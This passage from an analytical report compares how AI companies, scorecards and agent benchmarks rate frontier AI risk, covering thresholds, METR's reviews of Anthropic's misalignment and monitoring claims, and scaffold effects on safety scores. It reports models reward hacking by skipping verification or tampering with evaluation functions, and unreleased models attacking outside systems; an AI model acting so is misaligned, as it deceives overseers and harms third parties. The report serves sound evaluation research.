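| Cyber | OpenAI, Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or plans and runs new kinds of attack | Not stated | The model, with little or no human direction | Before |
| Cyber | Anthropic | No threshold | – | – | – |
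| Cyber | Google DeepMind, level 1 | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | No generative AI | Not stated | Before |
| AI research | OpenAI, High | Equivalent to giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 | OpenAI's staff | Before |
| AI research | OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or progress five times as fast for several months | Progress in 2024 | The model | Before |
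| AI research | Anthropic | Progress twice as fast, plausibly because of automation | Progress without significant AI help | Not stated | Before |
| AI research | Google DeepMind | Progress "substantially accelerating" because of the model's use | Historical rates | Not stated | Before |
| All | Anthropic, risk ratings | The company's judgment of the remaining risk of catastrophe | Not stated | People or the model | After |

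Some of these definitions are changing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates since February to the thresholds for AI research and novel weapons, so the wording for novel weapons may have changed since April. OpenAI announced in August that it would revise its framework too, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

The three companies agree most closely on the lower biology level. Anterola and colleagues think a common threshold is more feasible there than in other areas, but call the agreement "only textual". The companies differ most on cybersecurity. Anthropic put off setting a cyber threshold in an earlier version of its policy, then dropped the category in February 2026.

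### Levels as cut points

Risk levels divide a continuous scale into categories. A company labels a model "High" when the model's ability reaches the company's cut point. Cut points affect labels as intercepts affect numerical scores, so if two companies use different cut points for the same label, their ratings lack scalar equivalence.

Suppose company A calls a model "High" if it completes a simulated cyberattack in at least 10% of attempts, and company B requires at least 50%. If A's model succeeds 20% of the time and B's succeeds 40% of the time, A would report a "High" model and B wouldn't, even though B's model succeeds twice as often.

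In another case, from April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI classified it as High. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the same attack in six of ten. Anterola and colleagues judge that Mythos Preview would have counted as High under OpenAI's definition, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold. This is good evidence that the two labels came from different rules. It only weakly suggests that Mythos Preview was the better attacker, because two equally able models would differ by at least this much about 17% of the time with ten attempts each.

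A company's effective threshold also depends on how it handles doubt. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High for biology in 2025 while acknowledging that it lacked "definitive evidence", and Anthropic provisionally declared that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its lower biology threshold. Suppose two companies publish a threshold of 50, and their tests can place a model only to within 10 points. A company that applies the label unless it can rule the level out will label models that score 40 or more, while one that waits for proof will label only those that score 60 or more. Google DeepMind judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its biology level. That could reflect a less capable model, a higher threshold or a different way of handling doubt, and the label alone doesn't show which.

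Companies may not apply their thresholds as written. Anthropic said in April 2026 that "many models already" give significant help under a literal reading of its novel-weapons threshold. It thought this reading poorly matched the risk it had in mind and said it would probably change the wording.

There is no common threshold for severe harm. OpenAI reserves the term "severe harm" for events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

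### Risk compared with what?

Many thresholds are based on an increase in risk, and the size of that increase depends on the starting point. Suppose analysts expect 21 successful attacks a year once a company releases its new model.

| Baseline | Attacks expected without the new model | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 110% |
| The company's previous model | 18 | 17% |
| A rival's model already on sale | 20 | 5% |

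If "High" means an increase of at least 50%, the new model is High compared with having no AI, but well below High on the other two comparisons. Using the previous release as the baseline each time can also hide a large cumulative change. Five releases that each raise the number of attacks by 17% more than double it, but none of them crosses the threshold.

Fixed baselines avoid this drift, and OpenAI uses them for biology (the tools of 2021) and for AI research (2024). But they become outdated. Few attackers in 2026 are limited to the tools of 2021, so a new model could meet the definition of High without giving attackers anything they can't already get.

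OpenAI has also allowed for comparisons with rivals. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. Such a comparison can help a company decide on one release, since withholding a model does little good if attackers can use an equivalent one. But if two companies release equally dangerous models, each can correctly say that its own adds almost nothing to the risk given the other's, although together they account for the whole increase. A comparison with no AI shows how much danger the industry has added.

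SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered Model 2, one of its newest models, a "noticeable improvement" on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks, but a smaller leap than Mythos Preview had been. A model that makes a smaller leap from a higher starting point can still be far more capable than the baseline originally used for any risk threshold.

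### A proposal for common thresholds

Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold in each area, with a shared way to measure it. Any company could set a stricter threshold. For misuse, they convert each company's wording into expected harm. For AI research, they use the rate of progress because they think nobody can yet model the harm.

| Area | Common quantity | Proposed minimum | Main missing data |
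|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Expected harm in dollars per year | Any full completion of the simulated network attack, with a fixed amount of computing | How well safeguards keep attackers out |
| Biology | Expected casualties | None yet | Experts' estimates of how much AI helps at each stage |
| AI research | Rate of progress | Five times the earlier trend for at least three months | Whether AI caused the acceleration |

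The cyber calculation starts from a formula for each type of attack:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

For phishing without AI, they assume 80 million attempts a year, a 10% chance of success and $10,000 of harm per success, which comes to $80 billion a year. They chose the figures for ten types of attack so that the total matched an outside estimate of $500 billion a year for all cybercrime, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They then recalculated the harm with AI raising the number of attempts and, for some attacks, the chance of success. With public access to a model at Mythos Preview's level, the total rose by $67.9 billion.

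The last step is to multiply the added harm by a figure for access. This figure is 1 for a model that anyone can use through an online service, lower for one limited to vetted customers, and potentially higher for one with downloadable weights. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, a company would have to reduce attackers' access to about 1.5% of what a public online service would give them.

The calculation makes its assumptions easy to see, but it can't yet support a precise limit. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they chose most of the inputs themselves, including the figures for access. They take the $1 billion figure from SB 53, where it refers to a single incident, but compare it with a year's worth of mostly small crimes. On a base of $500 billion, a 0.2% increase in cybercrime would reach that figure.

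Their proposed cyber threshold, which doesn't rely on the dollar figures, is the first full completion of the simulated attack. They chose it because no model had managed one before 2026. To keep one lucky attempt from deciding the result, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. This doesn't work, because the lower end of the interval they chose (Clopper-Pearson) is above zero after even one success. A model with a true success rate of 5% would have a 40% chance of crossing the threshold in ten attempts and a 92% chance in 50. Companies would need to agree on the number of attempts as well as the amount of computing, as Anterola and colleagues recommend.

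They divide a biological attack into six stages: planning, acquiring materials, enhancing the agent, formulating it, delivering it and evading detection. Multiplying the chances of success at each stage gives the chance that the whole attack succeeds. They argue that help with planning matters little while the laboratory and delivery stages remain hard. This holds in absolute terms, since doubling a one-in-a-million chance leaves it very small. But they suggest a doubling of the overall chance as a possible trigger, and doubling the chance of success at any one stage, even planning, would meet it. They therefore also require the help to be concentrated in acquisition, formulation and delivery.

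Nobody has the data to apply this test. There have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks from which to estimate a baseline, and no current evaluation is at once hard enough for the best models, accepted across companies and broad enough to cover every stage. Anthropic's trials with experts come closest. Participants' raw scores were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just short of the company's own signal of 2. Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so the gap between 1.97 and 2 may be due to chance.

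For AI research, Anterola and colleagues first tried to reconcile OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic's threshold, twice the normal pace for a year, produces an extra year of progress. OpenAI's, five times the normal pace for three months, also produces an extra year, since (5 − 1) × 3 = 12 months. They concluded that the thresholds can be equivalent, but this holds only for those exact durations. A company that kept up three times the normal pace for a year would cross Anthropic's threshold and never reach OpenAI's. Anterola and colleagues adopted OpenAI's figure as the common minimum because it is less demanding, letting a company go further before it must act.

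They tested the minimum on Mythos Preview, using a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's best score rose from 145 to 161 in 134 days, or about 43.6 points a year, which is 2.7 times the earlier trend of about 16.4. That is more than Anthropic's doubling but well short of five times. This doesn't show that Mythos Preview crossed Anthropic's threshold, which refers to a year's progress and requires automation to be a plausible cause. The measure also lags, because a new model's score reflects research done before that model could help.

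OpenAI has since called for shared thresholds. In a post of 30 November, summarized in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company suggested measuring progress partly by how well models predict text. It left open where the first threshold should be and what evidence a developer would need to pass it.

### Should every company use the same threshold?

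One argument against a common threshold is that companies deploy their models differently. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that under established standards, an organization sets its criteria for acceptable risk after defining how and where people will use its system. A developer that serves a few vetted laboratories may reasonably tolerate more biological knowledge in its model than a developer that lets anyone download its model. Anterola and colleagues' own figures for access also support this argument, because by those figures the same model can be acceptable for internal use and unacceptable with open weights.

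Having different customers is a good reason for companies to act at different levels of risk, but it doesn't justify measuring those levels differently. Speed limits vary from road to road, yet drivers can compare them because they use the same units. A company could likewise report how often its model completes a standard attack, then explain why its customers justify a higher limit than a rival's.

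Limited deployment also protects less than it seems to, because an unreleased model can still attack outside systems, as the incidents of summer 2026 showed. OpenAI had not yet released Astra when it concluded that it could not rule out Critical abilities in the model. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it reported pausing internal work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter security requirements.

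### Two raters who both said "low"

Two raters can also choose the same level for different reasons. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) from "very low" to "low". SiliconANGLE reports that the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Anthropic based its rating on several claims, including that its models probably lacked strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

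METR reviewed that part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to alignment training and safeguards than Anthropic did, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

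The different reasons matter for the next model. Suppose two raters estimate the risk by multiplying three chances, with invented numbers:

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model is able to cause a catastrophe | 20% | 2.5% |
| It would try to | 10% | 50% |
| Safeguards would fail | 50% | 80% |
| Risk now | 1% | 1% |
| Risk if a new model is certainly able to | 5% | 40% |

Both raters put today's risk at 1%, but Rater 2 would consider a more capable model with the same training and safeguards eight times as risky as Rater 1 would. METR reasons more like Rater 2, so its agreement with Anthropic about the models of July 2026 offers little reassurance about later ones.

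The agreement is also weaker evidence than two independent assessments would be. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so if it omitted an incident, both raters would have been misled. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it. It removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes that didn't affect its conclusions. METR was also assessing a claim that Anthropic had already worded, so its agreement doesn't show that it would have chosen "low" on a scale of its own.

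METR had far more access for its next review, which covered the risk from automated AI research. Anthropic had rated this risk "low" and judged, with less confidence than before, that the pace of progress had not yet doubled. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Outsiders can do little to settle the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

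## Why do scorecards of AI companies disagree?

Scorecards of AI companies disagree because they cover different subjects and because their graders judge the same evidence differently. How each scorecard weights those subjects probably matters less, at least if AI scorecards resemble the ratings that investors use to judge corporate sustainability.

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six raters that score companies on environmental, social and governance practices. It sorted the raters' several hundred indicators into a common list of more than 60 categories, then divided the differences between the raters' scores into three parts.

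| Source of disagreement | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The raters score a company differently in the same category | 56% |
| Scope | The raters include different categories | 38% |
| Weight | The raters give the categories different importance | 6% |

Correlations between pairs of sustainability raters averaged .54 and ranged from .38 to .71, while credit ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's correlate at more than .9. Credit raters all try to judge whether a borrower will repay, and they can check their judgments against decades of defaults. Nobody has a comparable record for sustainability or for the safety of AI companies.

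Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which a rater's overall view of a company influenced the company's scores in individual categories. Their percentages come from hundreds of companies and may not hold for AI companies, but the three sources of disagreement are easy to look for in AI scorecards.

### The Future of Life Institute's index

The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute's staff compile evidence on each indicator into grading sheets. Seven reviewers, six of them academics, then assign grades from A+ to F in the domains that match their expertise. They decide for themselves how much each indicator counts within a domain.

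The sheets describe what each grade means, so that reviewers grade companies against a standard rather than against each other. In the December 2025 edition, for example, a D for current harms meant "frequent safety failures" and weak robustness.

The institute converts letter grades to numbers (4.3 for an A+, 4.0 for an A, 3.7 for an A-, and so on down to 0 for an F). It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domains. A domain with four indicators therefore counts as much as one with ten.

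| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | Both times |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | Both times |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | Both times |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | July only |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) | Both times |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | Neither time |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | December only |
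| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | Neither time |
| Mistral | Not rated | 0.33 (F) | Not in July |

In July, existential safety was the weakest domain. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a D+, and six of the nine companies got an F.

Letter grades can exaggerate small changes. OpenAI's score fell by 0.03 points to 2.28, which lowered its grade from a C+ to a C because a C+ starts at 2.3 and the Future of Life Institute rounds down. Google DeepMind's score fell by more than twice as much, but it kept its C. The text of the July report still lists OpenAI's 2.28 as a C+, although the scorecard beside it shows a C. The institute's web page gives a coarser conversion with no pluses or minuses. Rounding down on that scale would give Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D and the other five companies an F.

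OpenAI's score may have dropped for reasons unrelated to the company. Between the two editions, two reviewers left the panel and one joined, and the institute added indicators for major safety incidents and military use. Ordinary differences between reviewers could also explain the drop. Suppose four reviewers grade each of the six domains, and their grades vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.7. The average of the 24 grades then has a standard error of 0.7 / √24, or about 0.14, which is nearly five times the size of OpenAI's drop.

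The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't work out the real figure. They also can't tell whether a domain score of 2.0 came from three Cs or from one A and two Ds.

### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI rates a narrower subject, the text of companies' safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, took their 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and applied them to the twelve frameworks available in October 2025. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions:

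- Risk identification covers how a company finds known and unknown risks and works out how they could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk a company will accept and how it measures whether it is near that limit.
- Risk treatment covers safeguards and checks on whether they work.
- Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who oversees them and what the company discloses.

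One criterion is whether a company states the most risk it is willing to accept, perhaps as a number of deaths. A company can score 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% on each criterion. A firm commitment ("we will") scores higher than a discretionary one ("we may consider"). One researcher scored the first three dimensions, another scored governance, and two more reviewed all the scores.

Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and the Emirati company G42 with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A framework that matched the best score any company got on each criterion would get 54%.

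These percentages don't correspond to school grades, because the criteria describe an ideal that other industries took decades to approach. Converting Anthropic's 34% to the institute's scale by taking 34% of 4.3 would give 1.46, a D+, but the institute's reviewers gave the same framework 2.65, a C+. SaferAI's scores are also hard to compare over time, because its earlier ratings, described in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, were out of 5 and drew on all of a company's public documents.

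Under SaferAI's criteria, a company gets credit for having a process, even if the process is poor. For example, it can get credit for setting a danger threshold that is far too high. It can also get credit for a promise it doesn't keep. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but Stelling and colleagues report that it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish such results.

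### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

People often cite a third scorecard alongside these two, although it doesn't rate safety. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) scored how much developers disclose about matters such as training data, computing power and how people use their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM led with 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14. Neither the institute nor SaferAI rated IBM.

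A developer can score high on transparency and still have poor safety. One that openly described a careless training process could outscore a careful developer that kept its process secret.

Even two ratings of openness can disagree. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers ranked xAI fourth of eight companies for information sharing and Meta last. The transparency index ranked Meta in the middle and xAI joint last. The reviewers considered, among other things, whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models and whether it lobbies against safety laws. They marked Meta down for aggressive lobbying and for its leaders' dismissal of existential risk, neither of which involves keeping training data secret.

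### How closely two scorecards agree

The institute's December 2025 grades for safety frameworks are the best match for SaferAI's ratings. Both organizations read the frameworks published by the autumn of 2025, and the institute's four indicators here are the same as SaferAI's four dimensions. Five companies with frameworks appear in both scorecards.

| Company | SaferAI's score | SaferAI's rank | Institute's score | Institute's rank | Squared difference in rank |
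|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 1 | 2.65 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2 | 2.55 | 2 | 0 |
| Meta | 21% | 3 | 1.62 | 4 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 4 | 2.45 | 3 | 1 |
| xAI | 16% | 5 | 1.50 | 5 | 0 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. With n companies, it is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24) = .90

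That correlation is high, but five companies are too few to establish much. They can be ranked in 120 ways, and five of those rankings would match the institute's at least this closely, so chance alone would produce such a match about 4% of the time. A rough 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from barely above 0 to .99.

The correlation also depends on whether the grades are letters or numbers. The institute gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for their frameworks, and Meta and xAI a D+. Using these letters instead of the numbers lowers the correlation to .58, because companies with the same letter are tied, which removes most of the order on which the two scorecards agree.

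The three Chinese companies had no published framework. Including them with a SaferAI score of zero each would raise the correlation to .96, but it is much easier for raters to agree that a framework doesn't exist than to agree on how good one is.

Ranks also hide the largest disagreement, which is over how far Google DeepMind is from OpenAI and Meta. The institute's reviewers put it 0.10 points behind OpenAI and 0.83 ahead of Meta, while SaferAI put it 13 percentage points behind OpenAI and one behind Meta. The order of Google DeepMind and Meta in SaferAI's ranking means little, because a revision of SaferAI's paper also changed Anthropic's score by one point, from 35% to 34%.

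### A disagreement about measurement

Stelling and colleagues noticed that the institute ranked Google DeepMind above Meta, while they did not. They attribute the difference to scope, since other scorecards also consider evidence such as safety research and model cards. That helps explain the overall index, but not the grades for safety frameworks, for which the institute's reviewers had the same documents and the same four dimensions.

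Different weights for the four dimensions can't explain much of the gap either. SaferAI's scores for each dimension were as follows.

| Dimension | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 32% | 22% | 23% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 28% | 21% | 27% |
| Risk treatment | 38% | 27% | 20% |
| Risk governance | 35% | 12% | 15% |

Google DeepMind scores higher than Meta only on risk treatment. If only that dimension counted, Google DeepMind would be 7 points above Meta and OpenAI would be 18 points above Meta, placing Google DeepMind 39% of the way from Meta to OpenAI. Any other weighting would lower that percentage. The institute's reviewers put Google DeepMind 89% of the way (0.83 / 0.93).

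Most of the disagreement seems to come from how the organizations measure companies, although different weights within each dimension could explain some of it. SaferAI marked Google DeepMind down for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary" and gave Meta credit for describing specific ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers praised Google DeepMind for adding manipulation and misalignment to the risks it covers and found Meta's coverage narrow.

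The reviewers may also have graded Google DeepMind's framework generously because they thought better of the company in general. Google DeepMind outscored Meta in all six domains that December. This would be the rater effect that Berg and colleagues found, but readers can't distinguish it from a real difference between the companies using only the published averages.

### A disagreement about scope

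The ratings of Meta and xAI show more clearly how differences in scope lead to disagreement. Both scorecards rated Meta's framework above xAI's, but in the institute's overall December ranking, xAI was fourth with 1.17 and Meta was sixth with 1.10.

| Domain | xAI | Meta | xAI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.18 | 1.18 | 0.00 |
| Current harms | 0.57 | 1.33 | −0.76 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.50 | 1.62 | −0.12 |
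| Existential safety | 0.40 | 0.33 | +0.07 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.20 | 1.28 | −0.08 |
| Information sharing | 2.20 | 0.85 | +1.35 |

xAI's lead came almost entirely from information sharing. Without that domain, Meta would have been ahead by 1.15 to 0.97. The two scorecards don't contradict each other here, because SaferAI made no claim about lobbying or public statements.

Google DeepMind told The Guardian in July 2025 that the institute's index and SaferAI's ratings didn't take all of its safety work into account. This objection applies more to SaferAI's ratings, which deliberately exclude research, than to the index, which has an indicator for research. When Reuters asked xAI about the December index, it received what appeared to be an automated reply, "Legacy media lies".

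### Missing survey answers

The institute sends companies a survey on subjects they publish little about, such as whistleblowing and outside testing. The July 2026 survey had 35 questions, and five of the nine companies answered.

Answering the survey helps a company because taking part is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, and because the answers give reviewers evidence they wouldn't otherwise have. In December 2025, Google DeepMind had no public whistleblowing policy but received the highest assessment of governance quality because of the details in its survey response.

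Meta answered the survey in July after not answering in December, and rose from sixth place to fourth. xAI answered in December but not in July, and fell from fourth to seventh. The survey may have contributed to both changes, but Meta also published a new framework in April 2026, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticized xAI over reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors. Z.ai answered both times, and its score still fell by 0.24.

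Even a modest effect could change the ranking. If failing to answer lowered a company's grade by 0.3 in two of the six domains, its overall score would fall by 0.1. In December, that drop would have moved xAI from fourth place to sixth.

Reviewers also have to decide how to interpret missing information. Some found little to evaluate in the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. The lack of reports could mean that employees are safe to speak up, or that they are too afraid to. The institute acknowledges that it has trouble telling a company with poor practices from one that discloses little.

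SaferAI avoids this problem with surveys, but it doesn't score companies that have published no framework, whereas the institute gives them low grades. A company with a weak framework therefore appears near the bottom of SaferAI's ranking, while a company with no framework is left out.

### Whether agreement is independent confirmation

Both scorecards put Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks first and second. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the institute took its indicators for this domain from SaferAI. For the July 2026 edition, SaferAI also shared the evidence it had collected with the institute, though the institute's reviewers did all the grading.

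Agreement between two groups that read the same documents still suggests that Anthropic's high rank doesn't depend on one group's interpretation of its framework. But it provides very little evidence about what Anthropic does. The institute says it has to assume that official company reports are truthful, and Stelling and colleagues say outsiders can't tell good practice from good documentation without independent audits.

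The same problem arises within each organization. All the institute's reviewers work from the same grading sheets, so a mistake or omission in a sheet can affect all their grades. If the errors of seven reviewers correlate at 0.5, their average is only as precise as that of 7 / (1 + 6 × 0.5) = 1.75 independent reviewers. SaferAI's researchers revised their scores until few disagreements remained. This probably made the scores more consistent, but the final agreement doesn't show how closely the researchers would have agreed working separately.

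A scorecard based on different evidence would provide better confirmation. FAR.AI's jailbreak tests, for example, didn't rely on company documents, and they also separated Anthropic and OpenAI from Google and xAI. But those tests measured the strength of safeguards rather than the quality of frameworks. With only four companies, two unrelated ratings would have the same top two by chance one time in six.

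## Can safety ratings of AI agents be compared across operators?

Two operators can run the same model and correctly report different levels of risk. An operator rates the model together with its scaffold, tools, permissions and monitoring, all of which affect how much harm the agent can do. Suppose two banks use the same model for customer service, and fraudsters trick it into a false refund once in every 10,000 conversations at each bank. The first bank lets the agent refund up to $50 without approval, and the second up to $5,000. If fraudsters always take the maximum, the first bank loses an average of half a cent per conversation and the second loses 50 cents.

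Operators can also change how often an agent misbehaves. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks that they could cheat on, for example by skipping a verification step or tampering with a function that evaluates their work. Simple measures to harden the environments cut the rate of cheating by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, without making the models worse at the tasks. Those figures imply a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%, so an operator that hardened its systems could report a much lower rate than one that didn't. Task difficulty matters too, because models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions.

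### Safer agent or easier test?

When two operators share neither a test nor a system, a gap between their ratings can come from how they tested as well as from how safe their agents are. Suppose bank A reports that its agent breaks the rules in 2% of conversations on its own test, and bank B reports 6% on a different test. A's agent may be safer, or B's test may be harder. Knowing that the banks use the same model doesn't help, because each has built a different system around it. The banks may also have different rules, and model graders' verdicts change a great deal when a policy becomes stricter or more lenient. To find out why the ratings differ, each bank would have to let the other test its agent, together with the tools and account systems the agent uses.

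Even if one outside tester runs the same test on both agents, a fault in the test can look like a difference between them. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) compared software frameworks for building agents and at first found a 48-point gap between two of them on factual questions. The scoring code was meant to find the letter of the chosen answer, but it also accepted the pronoun "I". It correctly scored one framework's replies, which were usually single letters. The other framework gave long replies, often starting with "I can determine that", and the code took the "I" as the answer. Gringras found the bug only by reading the raw replies. Fixing it cut the gap to 15 points, and Gringras attributes the rest to formatting as well.

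### How scaffolds change safety scores

In the main experiment, Gringras gave six models the same questions with and without a scaffold. The 2,617 questions came from BBQ, TruthfulQA, a combination of two tests of whether models refuse the right requests, and a test of sycophancy toward users' opinions. The models answered directly and through three scaffolds:

- ReAct has the model alternate between reasoning and using simple tools, such as a calculator, for up to five rounds.
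- The multi-agent scaffold has a second copy of the model criticize the answer, which the first copy may then revise.
- Map-reduce has the model split the question into smaller ones, answer each separately and combine the results.

The table shows the share of safe answers and how many percentage points each scaffold added or removed. Gemini's figures leave out sycophancy.

| Model | Asked directly | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
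|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| All answers | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold hardly changed the average score, but map-reduce lowered it, and very unevenly. Opus led Llama 4 by 18 points when the models were tested directly, but the gap was less than 2 points with map-reduce. On the sycophancy questions alone, Opus resisted the user's opinion 49.0% of the time when asked directly and 32.2% with map-reduce, while Llama 4's rate rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. An operator using map-reduce therefore can't apply one standard correction to a model's published score to get a score for its own agent.

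Part of the drop comes from the test, because most of the questions were multiple choice and map-reduce usually removed the answer options from the smaller questions. When Gringras put the options back for 200 questions, four of the five models regained between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, and Llama 4 regained nothing. Bank customers seldom ask multiple-choice questions, so a bank that used map-reduce could report a drop in safety that its customers would never experience. The bank would have run the test correctly, and its agent really would differ from a competitor's, but the score would exaggerate the difference in risk.

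Knowing the type of scaffold isn't enough either, because two operators could both accurately say they use map-reduce and still have very different agents. On the same 50 BBQ questions with the same model, Gringras's version of map-reduce lowered accuracy by 28 points, while a version built with the LangChain framework, which showed the model the original question at every step, lowered it by 4.

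The instructions inside a scaffold can affect safety scores as much as its structure. Gringras tested three versions of a scaffold that called the model the same number of times but differed in how strongly they told it to check for bias. The most aggressive version lowered BBQ accuracy for all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. Most of the loss came from questions whose answers were in the text, where models more often said they couldn't tell. An operator that added such an instruction to make its agent safer could therefore get a worse safety score.

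These results are about answers to questions. The tools in the experiment couldn't move money or delete files, so the study can't show how permissions or human approval affect risk. Gringras also built much of the testing software with Opus, one of the models tested. Excluding Opus from the results reduces the average loss from map-reduce from 7.3 points to 5.6.

### One score for every scaffold

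Gringras used generalizability theory to estimate how reliably an average over the four scaffolds and four benchmarks distinguishes one model from another. The coefficient was .251, with a 95% interval from 0 to .879.

The interval rules out almost nothing except near-perfect reliability. The .251 estimate therefore doesn't prove that overall safety scores are unreliable, because the data fit good reliability nearly as well. Gringras concludes more modestly that a single overall score shouldn't determine whether a model is deployed. That is reasonable, since anyone relying on the score should have evidence that it works.

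The interval is so wide mainly because the calculation used only five models. Gemini had no valid sycophancy results, so Gringras left it out. The estimate also depended on the data and method. It was .58 without the sycophancy test, .37 with another method that could include Gemini, and 0 on the data before exclusions.

The interaction between model and benchmark accounted for 58.8% of the random variance, so the differences between models depended heavily on the benchmark. Adding benchmarks should therefore improve reliability more than adding scaffolds. Gringras projects a coefficient of .51 with eight scaffolds and 12 benchmarks. Tripling only the number of benchmarks would give about .50 if the interaction caused all of the error.

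The choice of scaffold can change a model's score substantially, even though it explained only 0.5% of the variation in individual answers in the study, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. The scaffold's share is small partly because scaffolds raised some scores and lowered others, so their effects partly canceled out. For DeepSeek on TruthfulQA, the best and worst setups differed by 47.5 points.

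### Whether agent benchmarks rank models alike

An operator that hasn't tested its own agent may choose a model based on published agent benchmarks. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on four of these benchmarks and compared the rankings.

| Benchmark | What it tests | How it scores the agent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | Carrying out harmful tasks for a user | Written criteria for each task |
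| AgentDojo | Falling for prompt injection | Checks on the state of the test environment |
| InjecAgent | Falling for prompt injection | Fixed rules |
| ODCV-Bench | Breaking constraints to meet a performance target | A language model's judgment |

Li and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when every benchmark gives the same ranking. They got .10 (p = .94) and concluded that there was no evidence of agreement. With four benchmarks, unrelated rankings give a W of .25 on average, and

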